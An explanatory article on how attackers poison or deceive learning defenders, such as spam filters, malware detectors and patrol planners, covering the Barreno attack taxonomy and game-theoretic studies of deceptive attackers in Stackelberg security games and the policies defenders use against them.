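# How attackers mislead defenders that learn from attacks

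## Learning defenders and the attackers who teach them

A learning defender is a person, program or organisation that changes its defence in response to the attacks or traffic it observes. Examples include a spam filter that updates itself on each week's mail and a conservation agency that moves its patrols based on where poachers have struck. Intrusion detectors, which watch a computer network for signs of a break-in, and malware detectors, which sort harmful programs from harmless ones, often learn in the same way. Because some of the information these defenders learn from comes from their opponents, an attacker can send inputs or stage attacks that mislead the defender, then exploit the resulting defence. Computer scientists study this problem as part of adversarial machine learning, while game theorists study it as the manipulation of a player who learns.

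### Why defenders learn at all

Early intrusion detectors used fixed rules, which an expert wrote to describe normal behaviour and intrusions. Such rules often fail to catch new kinds of intrusion, as Barreno, Nelson and colleagues observed in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (2006). That failure led researchers to try machine learning, in which a program works out its own rules from examples.

A learned rule also becomes less accurate over time unless it is updated, because the data a detector meets come to differ from the data it learned from. This is called concept drift, and in security attackers cause much of it deliberately. *Machine Learning (In) Security* (Ceschin, Gomes and colleagues, 2020) calls it an arms race, because attackers keep devising threats to overcome current defences. As a measure of the volume, *Trident* (Saul, Chia and colleagues, 2026) cites a Microsoft count of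 4.5 million new malware files blocked every day in 2025.

In *LAMDA*, Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025) measured how much a malware detector's performance can decline over time. They trained four standard detectors on Android apps from 2013 and 2014, then tested them on later apps without updating them. The best of the four missed under 2% of malware from the training years, 51% from 2016 and 2017, and 64% from 2018 to 2025. These figures are averages, and the rates varied widely between years. False alarms fell slightly over the same period, so an operator relying on user complaints would have had no warning of the decline.

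The standard remedy is to retrain the detector as new data arrive. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues, 2026) tested this on models that tell one family of Android malware from another. Models that never retrained averaged at most 84% accuracy, while models that retrained on every new batch of malware averaged between 93% and 97%. The researchers tuned their models on the test data, which inflates the accuracy of both groups, so the gap between the groups is more useful than the absolute figures.

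How much retraining a defender needs depends partly on what the detector looks at. In a study by Saul and colleagues of thirteen months of Windows files, a detector that examined files without running them started with an F1 score of 0.975 and fell to 0.91 a year later. (F1 combines the share of malware caught with the share of alarms that were correct, and 1 is perfect.) Their own system, which adds rules about what a program does when it runs, stayed at 0.975 without retraining. Attackers can easily repackage a file, but changing what it does may defeat its purpose. A year is a short trial, though, and even this system first had to learn its rules from labelled malware.

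### The loop, and where the attacker enters it

*A Simple and Agile Cloud Infrastructure to Support Cybersecurity Oriented Machine Learning* (2020) describes the kind of pipeline that malware detection relies on. The pipeline collects files from many feeds, computes their labels, retrains its models constantly and deploys new versions from time to time. Other learning defenders repeat a similar cycle of observing, labelling, updating and deploying, some much more slowly, and attackers can affect every step.

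At the observing step, the attacker supplies some of the data. A poacher does this just by choosing where to go. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Huang, Joseph and colleagues (2011) distinguish two forms of control. A spammer can write his messages however he likes, but they are only a fraction of the mail. Someone who adds traffic to a busy network can affect every hourly total that the detector records, but only by a limited amount, because the totals also include everyone else's traffic.

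Labelling means deciding which of the observed items were attacks. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) calls this a chicken-and-egg problem, since reliable labels for malware and network attacks typically do not exist. *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (2026) notes that when labels do exist, they tend to come late. Attackers often cannot control the labels, and they may not need to. In *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), a guide from the US standards agency NIST, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues describe attackers who submit files to shared threat-intelligence platforms, where antivirus signatures or other outside methods supply the labels. These attackers influence what the defender learns by choosing which files to submit. Some detectors use no labels and instead learn what is normal from recent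 traffic, including any traffic an attacker has added.

The updating step turns these data into a new defence, and this is where poisoning takes effect. An attacker poisons a system by controlling part of the data it learns from, which corrupts what it learns. Many learning methods assume that future data will resemble past data, but *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) points out that an attacker with some control over the training data can easily break that assumption. A defender that updates continuously is especially exposed because its rule is supposed to change, which gives an adversary "the opportunity to shape this change", as the 2006 paper puts it. Gradual attacks of this kind may be hard to detect.

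Once a new defence is deployed, the attacker can watch how it reacts. The defence also affects what data the next round of learning will contain. Before retraining one network detector that Huang and colleagues studied, the operators removed every event it had flagged. Events it had missed stayed in, so one week's mistakes became part of the next week's training data.

A defender can reduce the attacker's influence by relying more on prior knowledge and less on new data. But Barreno and colleagues noted in 2006 that a defence that gives new data less weight also adapts less to real changes, and adapting to those changes was the reason for using learning.

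### Decoys and their neighbours

A decoy here means an input or attack sent mainly to change what the defender learns, not for its immediate effect. A decoy email need not sell anything, and a decoy raid need not capture anything valuable, because the attacker benefits later from the change in the defence.

Evasion, by contrast, means getting past a defence as it stands, without changing what it has learned. A spammer who swaps a suspicious word for a rare synonym wants that message to arrive. The message may later end up in the filter's training data, but only as a side effect.

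A probe is an input that the attacker sends only to gather information. Saul and colleagues cite research showing that malware developers often submit early versions of their programs to public scanning services, read the results and revise the code until no scanner flags it. The attacker learns from the results, but a defender who collects the files can learn from them too. Whether a file is a probe therefore depends on the sender's purpose, which the defender usually cannot see.

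A honeypot is a decoy that the defender sets. Barreno and colleagues suggested in 2006 that a learning system might appear to permit an intrusion that it actually recognises. An attacker who fell for this would start using that intrusion, and the sudden rise in its frequency would reveal the attacker. In this case, the attacker is the one who learns from planted evidence. From here on, "decoy" alone means one that an attacker sends.

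### Two kinds of error and a classification of attacks

A false positive is something harmless that the defence treats as an attack. A false negative is an attack that the defence lets through. Suppose a spam filter checks 100 messages, 40 of them spam and 60 wanted. It blocks 36 of the spam messages and 2 of the wanted ones. The 2 wanted messages it blocked are false positives, or 3.3% of the wanted mail. The 4 spam messages it let through are false negatives, or 10% of the spam.

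Defenders can usually tolerate few false positives, because harmless items far outnumber attacks in most real data. When Saul and colleagues had a large language model classify programs from reports of their behaviour, it detected 96% of the malware but also flagged 8.8% of the harmless files, a rate they considered too high for practical use. Berruz Chungata and colleagues also mention the "boy who cried wolf" effect, in which users who see too many false alarms stop heeding warnings. An attacker can therefore gain from causing false alarms as well as from evading detection.

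That observation is one part of the classification that Barreno and colleagues introduced in 2006, which sorts attacks on learning systems along three axes.

The first axis is influence. A causative attack uses some control over the training data to change what the system learns. An exploratory attack exploits or investigates what the system has learned without changing it. The second axis is the kind of harm. An integrity attack produces false negatives, so that something harmful gets in. An availability attack causes so many errors, usually false positives, that the defence becomes unusable or interferes with legitimate use. The third axis is specificity, which is a matter of degree. A targeted attack concerns one message, program or victim, while an indiscriminate attack aims for any success in a broad class.

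The first two axes give four combinations, which Barreno and colleagues illustrated in 2010 with attacks on a spam filter. Each combination can be targeted or indiscriminate, which makes eight classes.

| | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|
| Causative | Innocent-looking mail trains the filter to accept a spam campaign still to come | Spam that contains ordinary words trains the filter to block wanted mail |
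| Exploratory | A spammer disguises a message so that the existing filter passes it | A spammer forges the victim's address as the sender, and bounced mail and angry replies bury the victim's inbox |

Decoys belong entirely to the causative row. The exploratory row includes both evasion and probing, so "exploratory" is a wider term than "evasion".

Huang and colleagues extended the scheme in 2011 by adding privacy as another kind of harm. This covers attacks that use a system's responses to extract confidential information, such as facts about the data it learned from. Vassilev and colleagues keep these three kinds of harm in the 2025 guide, but divide attacks by the stage at which they happen. Poisoning happens during training, while evasion and most privacy attacks happen during deployment.

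### Games in which the defender moves first

Huang and colleagues also modeled the contest as a game. The defender first chooses a learning procedure *H*, which turns a set of data *D* into a rule *f* = *H*(*D*). In an exploratory attack, the attacker chooses some of the inputs that *f* will judge. In a causative attack, the attacker also chooses part of *D*, and so indirectly influences *f*. The attacker may know *H* when making these choices.

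Game theorists model this order of play as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a strategy, possibly a randomised one, and a follower can observe it before responding. *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* (Gan, Guo and colleagues, 2019) studies the security version, in which a defender has more targets than guards. The defender commits to a probability of guarding each target. An attacker who watches for long enough can work out the probabilities, but cannot tell where the guards will be on a given day. Scheduling systems based on such models have helped Los Angeles airport, the US Coast Guard and the Federal Air Marshal Service allocate their patrols.

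The best commitment depends on the attacker's type, meaning what that attacker gains from a successful attack on each target and loses from a failed one. *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (2019) gives the example of an agency that guards two conservation areas against a poacher. The agency thinks the poacher is equally likely to be either of two types, and would like to patrol differently against each. One way to learn the type is to try a series of commitments and watch which target the attacker picks in response to each. But a poacher of one type can mislead the agency by attacking as the other type would.

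A defender who knows nothing about the attacker can still use a maximin strategy, which gives the defender the best result in the worst case. Computing it requires knowing only what each target is worth to the defender. Learning an attacker's type is worthwhile only if it leads to a better result than the maximin strategy does.

### Two ways to profit from a wrong lesson

The cases in the following sections show two patterns. In one, the attacker sends decoys, lets the defender learn from them, and then launches a different attack that the altered defence handles badly. The spam campaign in the table's first cell is an example, and Barreno and colleagues note that the plan fails unless the filter retrains on the decoys before the campaign begins. In the other, no second attack is necessary because the defender's errors are the attacker's goal, as when a merchant wants a security system to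 block a competitor's customers.

In the other pattern, the attacker never drops its false appearance. In Gan and colleagues' model, the attacker imitates another type while the defender is learning, and goes on attacking as that type would afterwards. It may therefore have to give up the target it would most like to hit, because the imitated type would prefer a different one. The attacker benefits only if it gains more from the defender's mistaken commitment than it loses by keeping up the pretence.

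The attacker might do even better by ceasing to imitate another type once the defender has settled on a strategy. Gan and colleagues acknowledge this but leave it out of their model, on the grounds that the change in behaviour would alert the defender and start a more complicated contest. If the attacker never switches, the record of attacks is exactly what an honest attacker of the imitated type would have produced, so the defender cannot use it to tell the two apart.

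## A patrol planner that learns what an attacker wants

What an attacker gains by imitating another type depends on what the defender would have done with the truth. Gan and colleagues worked this out for security games. They found that the attacker's best deception normally leaves the defender playing her maximin strategy, so she gains nothing by learning. (Papers in this field call the defender "she" and the attacker "he", which helps to keep the two apart.)

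### The game and its equilibrium

In a security game, one guard is enough to protect a target. A target's coverage is the probability that it has a guard on a given day, and the coverages cannot add up to more than the number of guards. The attacker knows the coverages and attacks one target.

Every target has four payoffs. If a guard is present, the attack fails, and the defender receives a reward *R* while the attacker receives a penalty *p*. If no guard is present, the attack succeeds, and the defender receives a penalty *P* while the attacker receives a reward *r*. When the target's coverage is *c*, the two sides can expect:

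- defender: *c* × *R* + (1 − *c*) × *P*
- attacker: (1 − *c*) × *r* + *c* × *p*

In the model, *R* is greater than *P* and *r* is greater than *p*, so extra coverage of a target always makes an attack on it better for the defender and worse for the attacker. The payoffs can differ from target to target, and the attacker's type is the full list of *r* and *p* values.

The standard prediction for such a game is its strong Stackelberg equilibrium. The defender commits to the coverages that give her the best result, knowing that the attacker will respond with the target that is best for him. The equilibrium is called "strong" because it assumes that if several targets are equally attractive to the attacker, he picks the one the defender would prefer. The defender can bring about this choice herself by lowering the coverage of that target by a tiny amount, which makes the attacker strictly prefer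 it and barely worsens her own result.

### Learning a type by trial

A planner who does not know *r* and *p* cannot compute this equilibrium, but she can experiment. Gan and colleagues use an example with one guard and two targets, A and B. The defender loses 1 if an attack on either target succeeds, and both sides get 0 if it fails. The planner has to discover that the attacker gains 3 from a success at A and 1 from a success at B.

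Suppose the guard is always on duty, so that B gets whatever coverage A does not. If A's coverage is *a*, an attack on A is worth 3 × (1 − *a*) to the attacker, and an attack on B is worth *a*. He therefore attacks A when *a* is below 3/4 and B when it is above. If the planner tries 1/2, he attacks A, so she raises A's coverage. If she then tries 7/8, he attacks B, so she lowers it. By repeatedly halving the remaining range, she approaches the switching point of 3/4 and can infer from it that he values A three times as much as B.

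More targets mean more of these switching points, so the search takes longer. Before 2022, the best known method needed a number of trials that grew with the cube of the number of targets. *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents* (Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues, 2022) presents a method in which the number of trials grows roughly in proportion to the number of targets. Both counts are for an attacker who responds truthfully in every trial.

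### What a false type earns

If the attacker in the example is truthful, the planner sets coverage at 3/4 for A and 1/4 for B. An attack on either target is worth 3/4 to him. He attacks A because of the tie rule and succeeds one time in four, so the defender's expected utility is −1/4. Guarding A more heavily would send him to B, where the guard is rarely present.

Now suppose the attacker always behaves as though a success at A were also worth only 1. His apparent switching point moves to 1/2, and the planner learns to cover each target with probability 1/2. He attacks A and succeeds half the time. His true utility is 3/2, twice what he got by behaving honestly, and the defender's utility falls to −1/2.

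Once the planner has settled, the attacker loses nothing by keeping up this pretence. An attacker who really valued the targets equally would be indifferent between them at these coverages, so attacking A is consistent with the pretence.

### Why the best deception leads to the maximin strategy

The type he imitates makes the game zero-sum, meaning that the attacker appears to gain whatever the defender loses. Gan and colleagues proved more generally that if the attacker can imitate any type that prefers success to failure, some optimal deception always leads the defender to a maximin strategy, whatever the attacker's true type.

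The proof first shows that the attacker can induce the defender to play her maximin strategy by acting as if the game were zero-sum, since that strategy is her best commitment in such a game. He can then attack the target he truly prefers under it. The proof also shows that no deception gives him more. Suppose one did, and it ended in an attack on some target. Since his utility at a target rises only when its coverage falls, this target would need less coverage than the maximin strategy requires there. But an attack on it would then leave the defender with less than her maximin value, the amount the maximin strategy guarantees her against every attacker type. She would never choose such a commitment, because the maximin strategy would give her more.

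A stronger version of the theorem assumes that the maximin strategy gives every target some coverage and no target full coverage. Gan and colleagues consider this assumption mild, since a planner would rarely leave a target unguarded and rarely has enough guards to fully protect one. Under this assumption, every optimal deception, not just some, leads to the maximin strategy. Imitating the zero-sum type is always one of the optimal deceptions, so the result holds even if the planner has ruled out most types in advance, as long as she hasn't ruled out the zero-sum type.

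This makes learning pointless for the planner, since she could have computed the maximin strategy from *R* and *P* alone. Attackers with different aims would all show her the same switching points, and under the stronger version's assumption she receives exactly her maximin value against each. In the two-target example, knowing the attacker's true type would raise her payoff from −1/2 to −1/4, and the deception eliminates that gain.

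### Beyond security games

In a general Stackelberg game, the players' interests need not be directly opposed. Birmpas, Gan and colleagues (2020), in *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games*, showed that a deceptive follower can lead the leader to any outcome that gives her at least her maximin value, and to no others. To steer her to a particular strategy, he behaves as if he would respond to her other tempting options in the way that hurts her most. She cannot end up below her maximin value, because a leader who expected less would play her maximin strategy instead. The follower can compute his best false payoffs in time polynomial in the size of the game. Chen, Deng and Li (2022), in *Optimal Private Payoff Manipulation against Commitment in Extensive-form Games*, proved the same for games with several moves.

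In one version of an example from Birmpas and colleagues, deception raises the follower's payoff from 0.1 to 1 and lowers the leader's from 0.9 to 0. The leader might not choose the commitment the follower wants, because others look equally good to her. The paper shows that he can remove this uncertainty by giving up an arbitrarily small part of his gain.

Deception can also help the leader. *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* describes a prisoner's dilemma in which the leader commits first. An honest follower would betray a cooperative leader, so the leader betrays him and both get −2. If the follower convincingly pretends to prefer mutual cooperation, she cooperates and both get −1. In a security game, however, the attacker's best deception reduces the defender to her maximin value because, at any given target, coverage that helps one side hurts the other.

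### The poachers and the broken tie

The same paper's main example shows how a leader can fight back. The agency has two conservation areas but can patrol only one each day, and the poacher may be either of two types. The "even" type gains 1 from a successful raid on either area. The "lopsided" type gains 3 in area 1 but only 1/3 in area 2, perhaps because black-market prices have shifted. Either type loses 1 if caught. The agency loses 1 from a successful raid and gains 1 from an arrest in area 1 or 0.99 from an arrest in area 2.

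The agency could easily tell honest poachers apart by patrolling area 1 with probability 3/5 and area 2 with probability 2/5, because a lopsided poacher would then raid area 1 and an even poacher would raid area 2. The agency's best response to the lopsided type is to patrol the areas with probabilities 3/4 and 1/4, which earns it 1/2 and leaves the poacher with 0. Its best response to the even type is to patrol each area with probability 1/2, which earns it 0. With honest poachers, the agency would therefore average 1/4.

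A poacher who values the two areas unequally gains by acting like one who values them equally. The agency then patrols both areas equally, and he raids area 1, which earns him 1 instead of 0. The agency's average payoff drops to 0.

The remedy uses the fact that an even poacher facing equal patrols does not care which area he raids. The standard equilibrium has him raid area 1, which is very slightly better for the agency. The agency can instead shift a little patrol time from area 2 to area 1, so that an even poacher raids area 2. This lowers its payoff by 0.005 when the poacher really is even. But a lopsided poacher who wants to pass as even must now do the same, and he expects to lose 1/3 in area 2, so he does better by being honest. The agency's average recovers to 0.2475, just short of what it would get from honest poachers. If it ignored the poacher's apparent type and chose the best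 single patrol for both, it would average 0.

### Committing to a policy

Both papers generalize this trick. Before learning begins, the defender commits to a policy. For each type the attacker might appear to be, the policy specifies a set of coverages and the target she will steer that type towards when there is a tie. The attacker knows the policy and chooses which type to imitate. This creates a second Stackelberg game on top of the original one, in which the defender leads by choosing the policy.

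In the two-target example, the planner could commit to guarding A with probability 1/2 and B with probability 49/100 whenever the attacker appears to value the targets equally. To keep up that appearance, the attacker must then attack B, which is less guarded but worth little to him.

| Attacker's behaviour | Coverage of A and B | Target attacked | Attacker's true utility | Defender's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
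| Truthful | 3/4 and 1/4 | A | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| Pretends to value both equally, and the planner plays what she learned | 1/2 and 1/2 | A | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Same pretence, but the planner has committed to guard B slightly less | 1/2 and 49/100 | B | 0.51 | −0.51 |

The outcome in the last row is worse for the defender than her maximin value, but this attacker will avoid it by telling the truth. A referee of the paper by Gan and colleagues pointed out that the trick seems to rely on A being the more valuable target. An attacker who valued B more would benefit from B being less guarded, and so would have a new reason to lie. The planner therefore has to design her responses to all the possible attacker types together.

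To compare policies, the defender needs a measure of how good each one is. Gan and colleagues showed that her utility against the worst possible attacker type cannot distinguish a good policy from a naive one. No policy can give her more than the maximin value against a true zero-sum attacker, and the naive policy of playing whatever she learned already gives her that much.

They propose a different measure, the efficiency of a policy. For each attacker type, they divide the defender's utility when that attacker deceives her as well as he can by her utility when he is truthful. The policy's efficiency is the lowest of these ratios. It always lies between 0 and 1, and at 1 the defender loses nothing to deception.

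The ratios make sense only if no utility is negative, so the method first adds a constant to all the defender's payoffs. The size of that constant affects the ratio. In the two-target example, adding 1 turns −1/4 and −1/2 into 3/4 and 1/2, a ratio of about 0.67 for this attacker under the naive policy. Adding 10 gives 9.75 and 9.5, a ratio of about 0.97 for the same loss. Another referee called the measure somewhat ad hoc, and this sensitivity supports the complaint. Efficiencies are useful for ranking policies within one game, but a value of 0.9 is a poor guide to how much a real planner would lose.

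### Finding a good policy

When the list of possible types is finite, Gan and colleagues give an algorithm that finds the most efficient policy in polynomial time. It tests whether any policy can reach a given efficiency, such as 0.9, and repeats the test with higher or lower values until it has closed in on the maximum. Each test has four steps:

1. Compute the strong Stackelberg equilibrium for every type, assuming the attacker is truthful.
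2. Sort the types by the defender's utility in these equilibria, from highest to lowest.
3. Work down the list. For each type, find the lowest coverage at every target that meets two conditions. An attack there must give the defender at least 0.9 of her truthful utility against this type, and no type higher on the list may gain by imitating this one. The policy steers the type to the target it likes best at these coverages, and never uses more coverage than the type's equilibrium did.
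4. Check whether the finished policy reaches 0.9. If it does not, no policy can.

Because the types are sorted, the algorithm can handle them one at a time. The defender can tolerate a lower type imitating a higher one, because she would still receive at least 0.9 of her truthful utility against the higher type, which is no less than 0.9 of her truthful utility against the lower one. Under the finished policy, though, no such imitation occurs, because every type does best by being honest. In tests on an ordinary computer, the algorithm handled 5,000 types and 500 targets, not counting the time needed to compute the equilibria.

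The method relies on the simple structure of security games, where each side's utility at a target depends only on the coverage there. In general Stackelberg games, finding the most efficient policy is NP-hard, so there is almost certainly no fast algorithm for it. *Imitative Follower Deception* reports a similar hardness result for a leader who knows how likely each type is and wants to maximize her average utility. With *k* possible types, a simple algorithm guarantees her 1/*k* of the best achievable utility, and no fast algorithm can guarantee much more unless P = NP.

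The defender's problem becomes easier if she adds randomness by using a mixed policy, which responds to an apparent type by drawing at random from several combinations of patrol and target. In one example with three equally likely poacher types, no ordinary policy earns the defender more than 1/3 on average, while a mixed policy earns 2/3. Two of the types each want a particular area. If the defender tosses a coin to decide where to steer any poacher who seems to value both areas equally, neither of these two can count on getting the area he wants by pretending to be that type. The best mixed policy that gives no type a reason to pretend to be another is also easy to compute by solving a linear program.

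Gan and colleagues use a similar idea when the list of types is infinite or unknown. Their heuristic is based on quantal response, a model of imperfectly rational players who choose better options more often but sometimes choose worse ones. The planner plays the coverages she has learned. Whenever the attacker's apparent type is indifferent between several targets, she steers him to one of them at random, with probability proportional to *e* raised to the power *φu*, where *u* is her utility from an attack on that target. The parameter *φ* sets how strongly she favours targets that are better for her. An honest attacker loses nothing, since the targets are equally good to him, but an imitator may be sent to a target he dislikes.

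The two-target example shows the limits of this heuristic. With coverage of 1/2 on each target, the defender is equally well off whichever one the attacker hits, so she steers him to each with probability 1/2. His expected utility from the pretence falls from 3/2 to 1, which is still more than the 3/4 he gets by being honest, and the defender's own utility is still −1/2.

### What the simulations found

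Gan and colleagues tested their policies on randomly generated games, typically with 50 targets, 10 guards and 100 possible attacker types. A parameter controlled how close each type was to zero-sum, and each result was averaged over at least 50 runs. When all the types were random, the naive policy, which ignores deception, did almost as well as the optimal one.

Adding the exact zero-sum type to the list changed the results. The naive policy's efficiency fell far below the optimal policy's, which came close to 1 in some games. The quantal-response heuristic usually landed in between. The theorem explains the change. Every attacker wants to pose as the zero-sum type, but a random list of 100 types is unlikely to contain it, which leaves attackers with poorer disguises.

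The simulations that include the zero-sum type are probably the better guide for real patrols. Gan and colleagues regard such an attacker as very natural in security, where attackers often aim to hurt the defender, and few planners could confidently rule him out. A planner who knew that no attacker could have zero-sum aims might lose little by ignoring deception.

*Imitative Follower Deception* simulates general games and weights the follower types by how likely they are. In these simulations, too, a naive leader usually did nearly as well as if the follower had been honest, because some lies helped her and offset those that hurt. The harm grew with the number of possible types and was clearer when the types differed in how hostile they were. Much larger losses are still possible. The paper constructs a small game in which ignoring deception cuts the leader's utility by an arbitrarily large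 factor.

### Does the attacker have the patience to lie?

Although the paper is about a learning defender, its model contains no learning process, as one referee complained. Gan and colleagues treat learning as a single step in which the attacker reports a type. They ignore what both sides gain and lose during learning because, they argue, it is quick and the resulting commitment lasts for many rounds. Another referee doubted that real defenders separate learning so cleanly from acting on what they have learned.

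The attacker loses something by pretending during the trials, but the loss can be small. In the two-target example, suppose the planner tries a coverage of 5/8 for A. The attacker would prefer to attack A, which is worth 9/8 to him, but a type that valued both targets equally would attack B, which is worth 5/8. Imitating that type loses him 1/2 in that round. Once the planner has settled on equal coverage, he earns 3/4 more per round than an honest attacker would, so a single round more than makes up for the loss.

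This calculation assumes that the attacker cares about later rounds as much as the present one. Haghtalab and colleagues instead study an attacker who values each round at a fraction *γ* of the one before, perhaps because he may not be around to benefit. If the planner waits *D* rounds before acting on anything she observes, and payoffs lie between 0 and 1, he can gain at most *γ*ᴰ/(1 − *γ*) from misleading her in one round. With *γ* at 0.9 and a delay of 50 rounds, that is about 0.05. He will not give up more than this in any round to mislead her, so his responses are close to truthful, and the researchers' learning method tolerates the small errors that remain.

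Delay is an attractive defence because it requires no list of types, but it does not work against an attacker who is as patient as the planner. It also slows the planner's response to real information, and in conservation 50 rounds could easily take years.

### Dropping the pretence, and knowing the policy

The assumption that the attacker never drops his disguise matters less than it first seems when the planner is naive. In the optimal deception, she adopts the maximin strategy and he already attacks the target he truly prefers under it, so he has no reason to change his behaviour. The assumption does rule out deceptions in which he persuades her to guard the wrong places and then drops the disguise. The counter-measures also depend on it, because they work by forcing an imitator to attack where the imitated type would. An attacker who could drop the disguise after the planner had committed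 to a strategy would escape that penalty. *Imitative Follower Deception* leaves this case open, but tentatively suggests that a suitable policy could still guarantee the planner what she would get from the best single strategy for all types.

The attacker in these models also knows the planner's policy, either because she announces it or because he has dealt with her often enough to work it out. To imitate the zero-sum type, he must know her payoffs too. Keeping them secret gives her limited protection, as Chen, Deng and colleagues (2023) found in *Learning to Manipulate a Commitment Optimizer*. A follower who starts with no knowledge of the leader's payoffs can present her with a series of false types, watch how she responds to each, and learn his best deception after a polynomial number of attempts.

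The leader in the model believes that each false type is a different person, and she always responds with her best commitment. These assumptions fit an online platform where anyone can open new accounts better than a nature reserve, where a poacher has few chances to start over.

Keeping the policy secret would hurt the planner, because the policy deters lying only if the attacker knows that lying will not help him. He must also believe the planner will stick to the policy, even when that means accepting a slightly worse result than she could have had.

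### When learning still pays

The maximin theorem applies to a planner who learns first and then plays the best commitment for the type she thinks she has found. *Is Learning Effective in Dynamic Strategic Interactions?* (Albert, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) gives the planner more power by letting her commit at the outset to a complete plan for every round, including how she will use each of the follower's responses. The follower is fully strategic and as patient as she is.

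A well-known result about pricing suggests that even this should not help. A seller who repeatedly meets the same buyer, without knowing what the item is worth to him, can do no better than always charge the price that would be best for a single sale. If she lowered the price after a refusal, the buyer would refuse to get the lower price.

Albert and colleagues argue that pricing is an exception. In games with randomly generated follower payoffs, the probability that a leader can profit from learning approaches 1 as the number of follower types grows. In one of their two-round examples, the best fixed strategy earns the leader 5 1/6 per round and the best plan earns 5 3/8. Under that plan, one type of follower reveals himself by giving up 1 in the first round, because the leader has promised him a more favourable strategy in the second. Part of the gain comes from her ability to make this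 promise, and part from what she learns. In longer games she can wait until the final round to use what she has learned, so a follower who wanted to mislead her would have to keep up an act that lowers his payoff in every earlier round.

Their proof requires that, when the leader plays her best fixed strategy, some group of types responds differently from all the others. Pricing fails this test because one type of buyer is always indifferent between buying and refusing. Security games may often fail it too, since the best coverages tend to leave an attacker indifferent between targets, as they do in the two-target example. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so learning might still help the leader in such games, but a result about random games is weak evidence about patrols.

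How much the planner gains from learning also depends on her goal. Albert and colleagues maximise her average utility, given known probabilities for the attacker types. They contrast this with earlier work showing that learning generally does not help a leader who wants to maximise her worst-case result. That agrees with Gan and colleagues' finding that no policy beats the maximin value against a zero-sum attacker. Learning more about her attackers is therefore more useful to a planner who already has good evidence about who they are than to one who must prepare for the worst.

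*Learning under Bounded Manipulation for Quadratic Incentive Design* (Güçlü, Bose and Başar, 2026), the most recent extension, limits how much the follower can lie. The leader estimates a single number, the follower's type, from noisy observations of his actions. Each departure from his honest response uses up part of a fixed budget. If he has no budget for lying, the leader's total loss over *T* rounds grows only like the logarithm of *T*, so her average loss per round shrinks towards zero. Her worst-case total loss grows roughly linearly with the budget. If the budget is proportional to *T*, her worst-case loss per round stays about the same, however long she learns.

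They also found a case in which a little lying by the follower helped the leader, because her learning rule was biased and the lies happened to push her estimate back towards the truth. A larger budget for lying then hurt her.

Nearly all these models assume a single attacker who always deceives when doing so is beneficial. *Decentralized Online Learning in General-Sum Stackelberg Games* (2024) extends the warning to leaders who learn only from their own rewards, but it also models only one follower. Real patrols rely on records that combine the actions of many poachers, only some of whom may be trying to mislead the defender.

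## A patrol planner that predicts behaviour from past attacks

The planner in the previous section knew that the attacker would choose his best target, but did not know what the attacker wanted. Other planners can estimate what a poacher would gain in each area, but real poachers often pick second-best targets. A planner can use records of past attacks to estimate how carefully poachers choose, and patrol accordingly. An attacker who understands this can make those records misleading.

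### A statistical model of choice

The usual model is quantal response, which Gan and colleagues borrowed for their heuristic. Let *Uᵢ* be what an attacker can expect to gain by attacking target *i* under the current patrol. With *n* targets, the model puts the probability that he attacks target *i* at

*qᵢ* = exp(*λUᵢ*) / (exp(*λU₁*) + exp(*λU₂*) + … + exp(*λUₙ*))

The rationality parameter *λ* describes how strongly the attacker favours better targets. At *λ* = 0 he picks at random, and as *λ* grows without limit he always picks the best one.

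Suppose target 1 is worth 1 to him and target 2 is worth 0. At *λ* = 0.5 the two exponentials are about 1.65 and 1, so he attacks target 1 with probability 1.65/2.65, or 62%, and target 2 with probability 38%. At *λ* = 5 the first exponential is about 148, and he attacks target 1 more than 99% of the time.

The planner chooses the *λ* that makes her records most probable, then computes the best patrol against an attacker with that *λ*. Nguyen and Sinha (2022), in *The Art of Manipulation*, mention two systems that have relied on such models. The US Coast Guard's PROTECT used quantal response to plan ferry protection. PAWS, which conservation groups have used in several national parks, used quantal response and its successors to predict where poachers would set traps.

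*Countering Attacker Data Manipulation in Security Games*, by Butler, Nguyen and Sinha, derives a condition that shows the weakness of this estimate. The best-fitting *λ* is the one at which the average gain per attack predicted by the model equals the average gain in the records. Attacks on poor targets lower the recorded average, which lowers the estimate of *λ*.

### One deceiver among many

Rangers who find a snare usually cannot tell who set it, so planners tend to fit a single *λ* to all the poachers together. *Partial Adversarial Behavior Deception in Security Games* (Nguyen, Sinha and He, 2021) examines the case where just one attacker is a deceiver. All the attackers in the model have the same payoffs, which the planner knows. The deceiver is perfectly rational, while the others choose honestly but imperfectly. He can add attacks to the records, up to *f* times the number of honest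 ones. Once the planner has fixed her patrol, he stops pretending and attacks whichever target is best for him.

*Decoding the Imitation Security Game*, by Nguyen, Vu and colleagues, includes a small game that illustrates this. The planner has one guard to protect two targets.

| | Attack on target 1 | Attack on target 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Guard at target 1 | planner 10, attacker 1 | planner −100, attacker 0 |
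| Guard at target 2 | planner −20, attacker 10 | planner 1, attacker −1 |

Suppose the guard is always at target 1 during the learning phase, so the two targets are worth 1 and 0 to an attacker, as in the calculation above. Honest poachers attack target 1 forty times and target 2 twenty times, which fits a *λ* of about 0.69. The rational attacker adds twenty attacks.

If he is honest, all twenty of his attacks are on target 1. The totals become 60 and 20, and the planner estimates *λ* at about 1.1. Her best patrol then guards target 1 about 78% of the time. He keeps attacking target 1 and gains about 3 per attack, while she averages about −2.6 per attack across all the poachers.

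If his twenty attacks are decoys on target 2, the totals are 40 and 40, and the estimate drops to 0. The planner concludes that poachers ignore her patrols and will attack each target half the time. Since she would lose 100 from an unguarded raid on target 2, she moves the guard there permanently and expects to average −9.5. But the honest poachers do respond to patrols, and nearly all of them now attack target 1. The deceiver also attacks target 1, gaining 10 each time, and the planner loses about 20 per attack.

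Each decoy earned him 0 when an attack on target 1 would have earned 1, so he gave up 20 in total over the twenty decoys. Against the new patrol, he earns about 7 more per attack than he would have if he had been honest, so he makes up the loss in three attacks. The payoffs in this game are extreme, and in a milder one he might take much longer to make up the loss.

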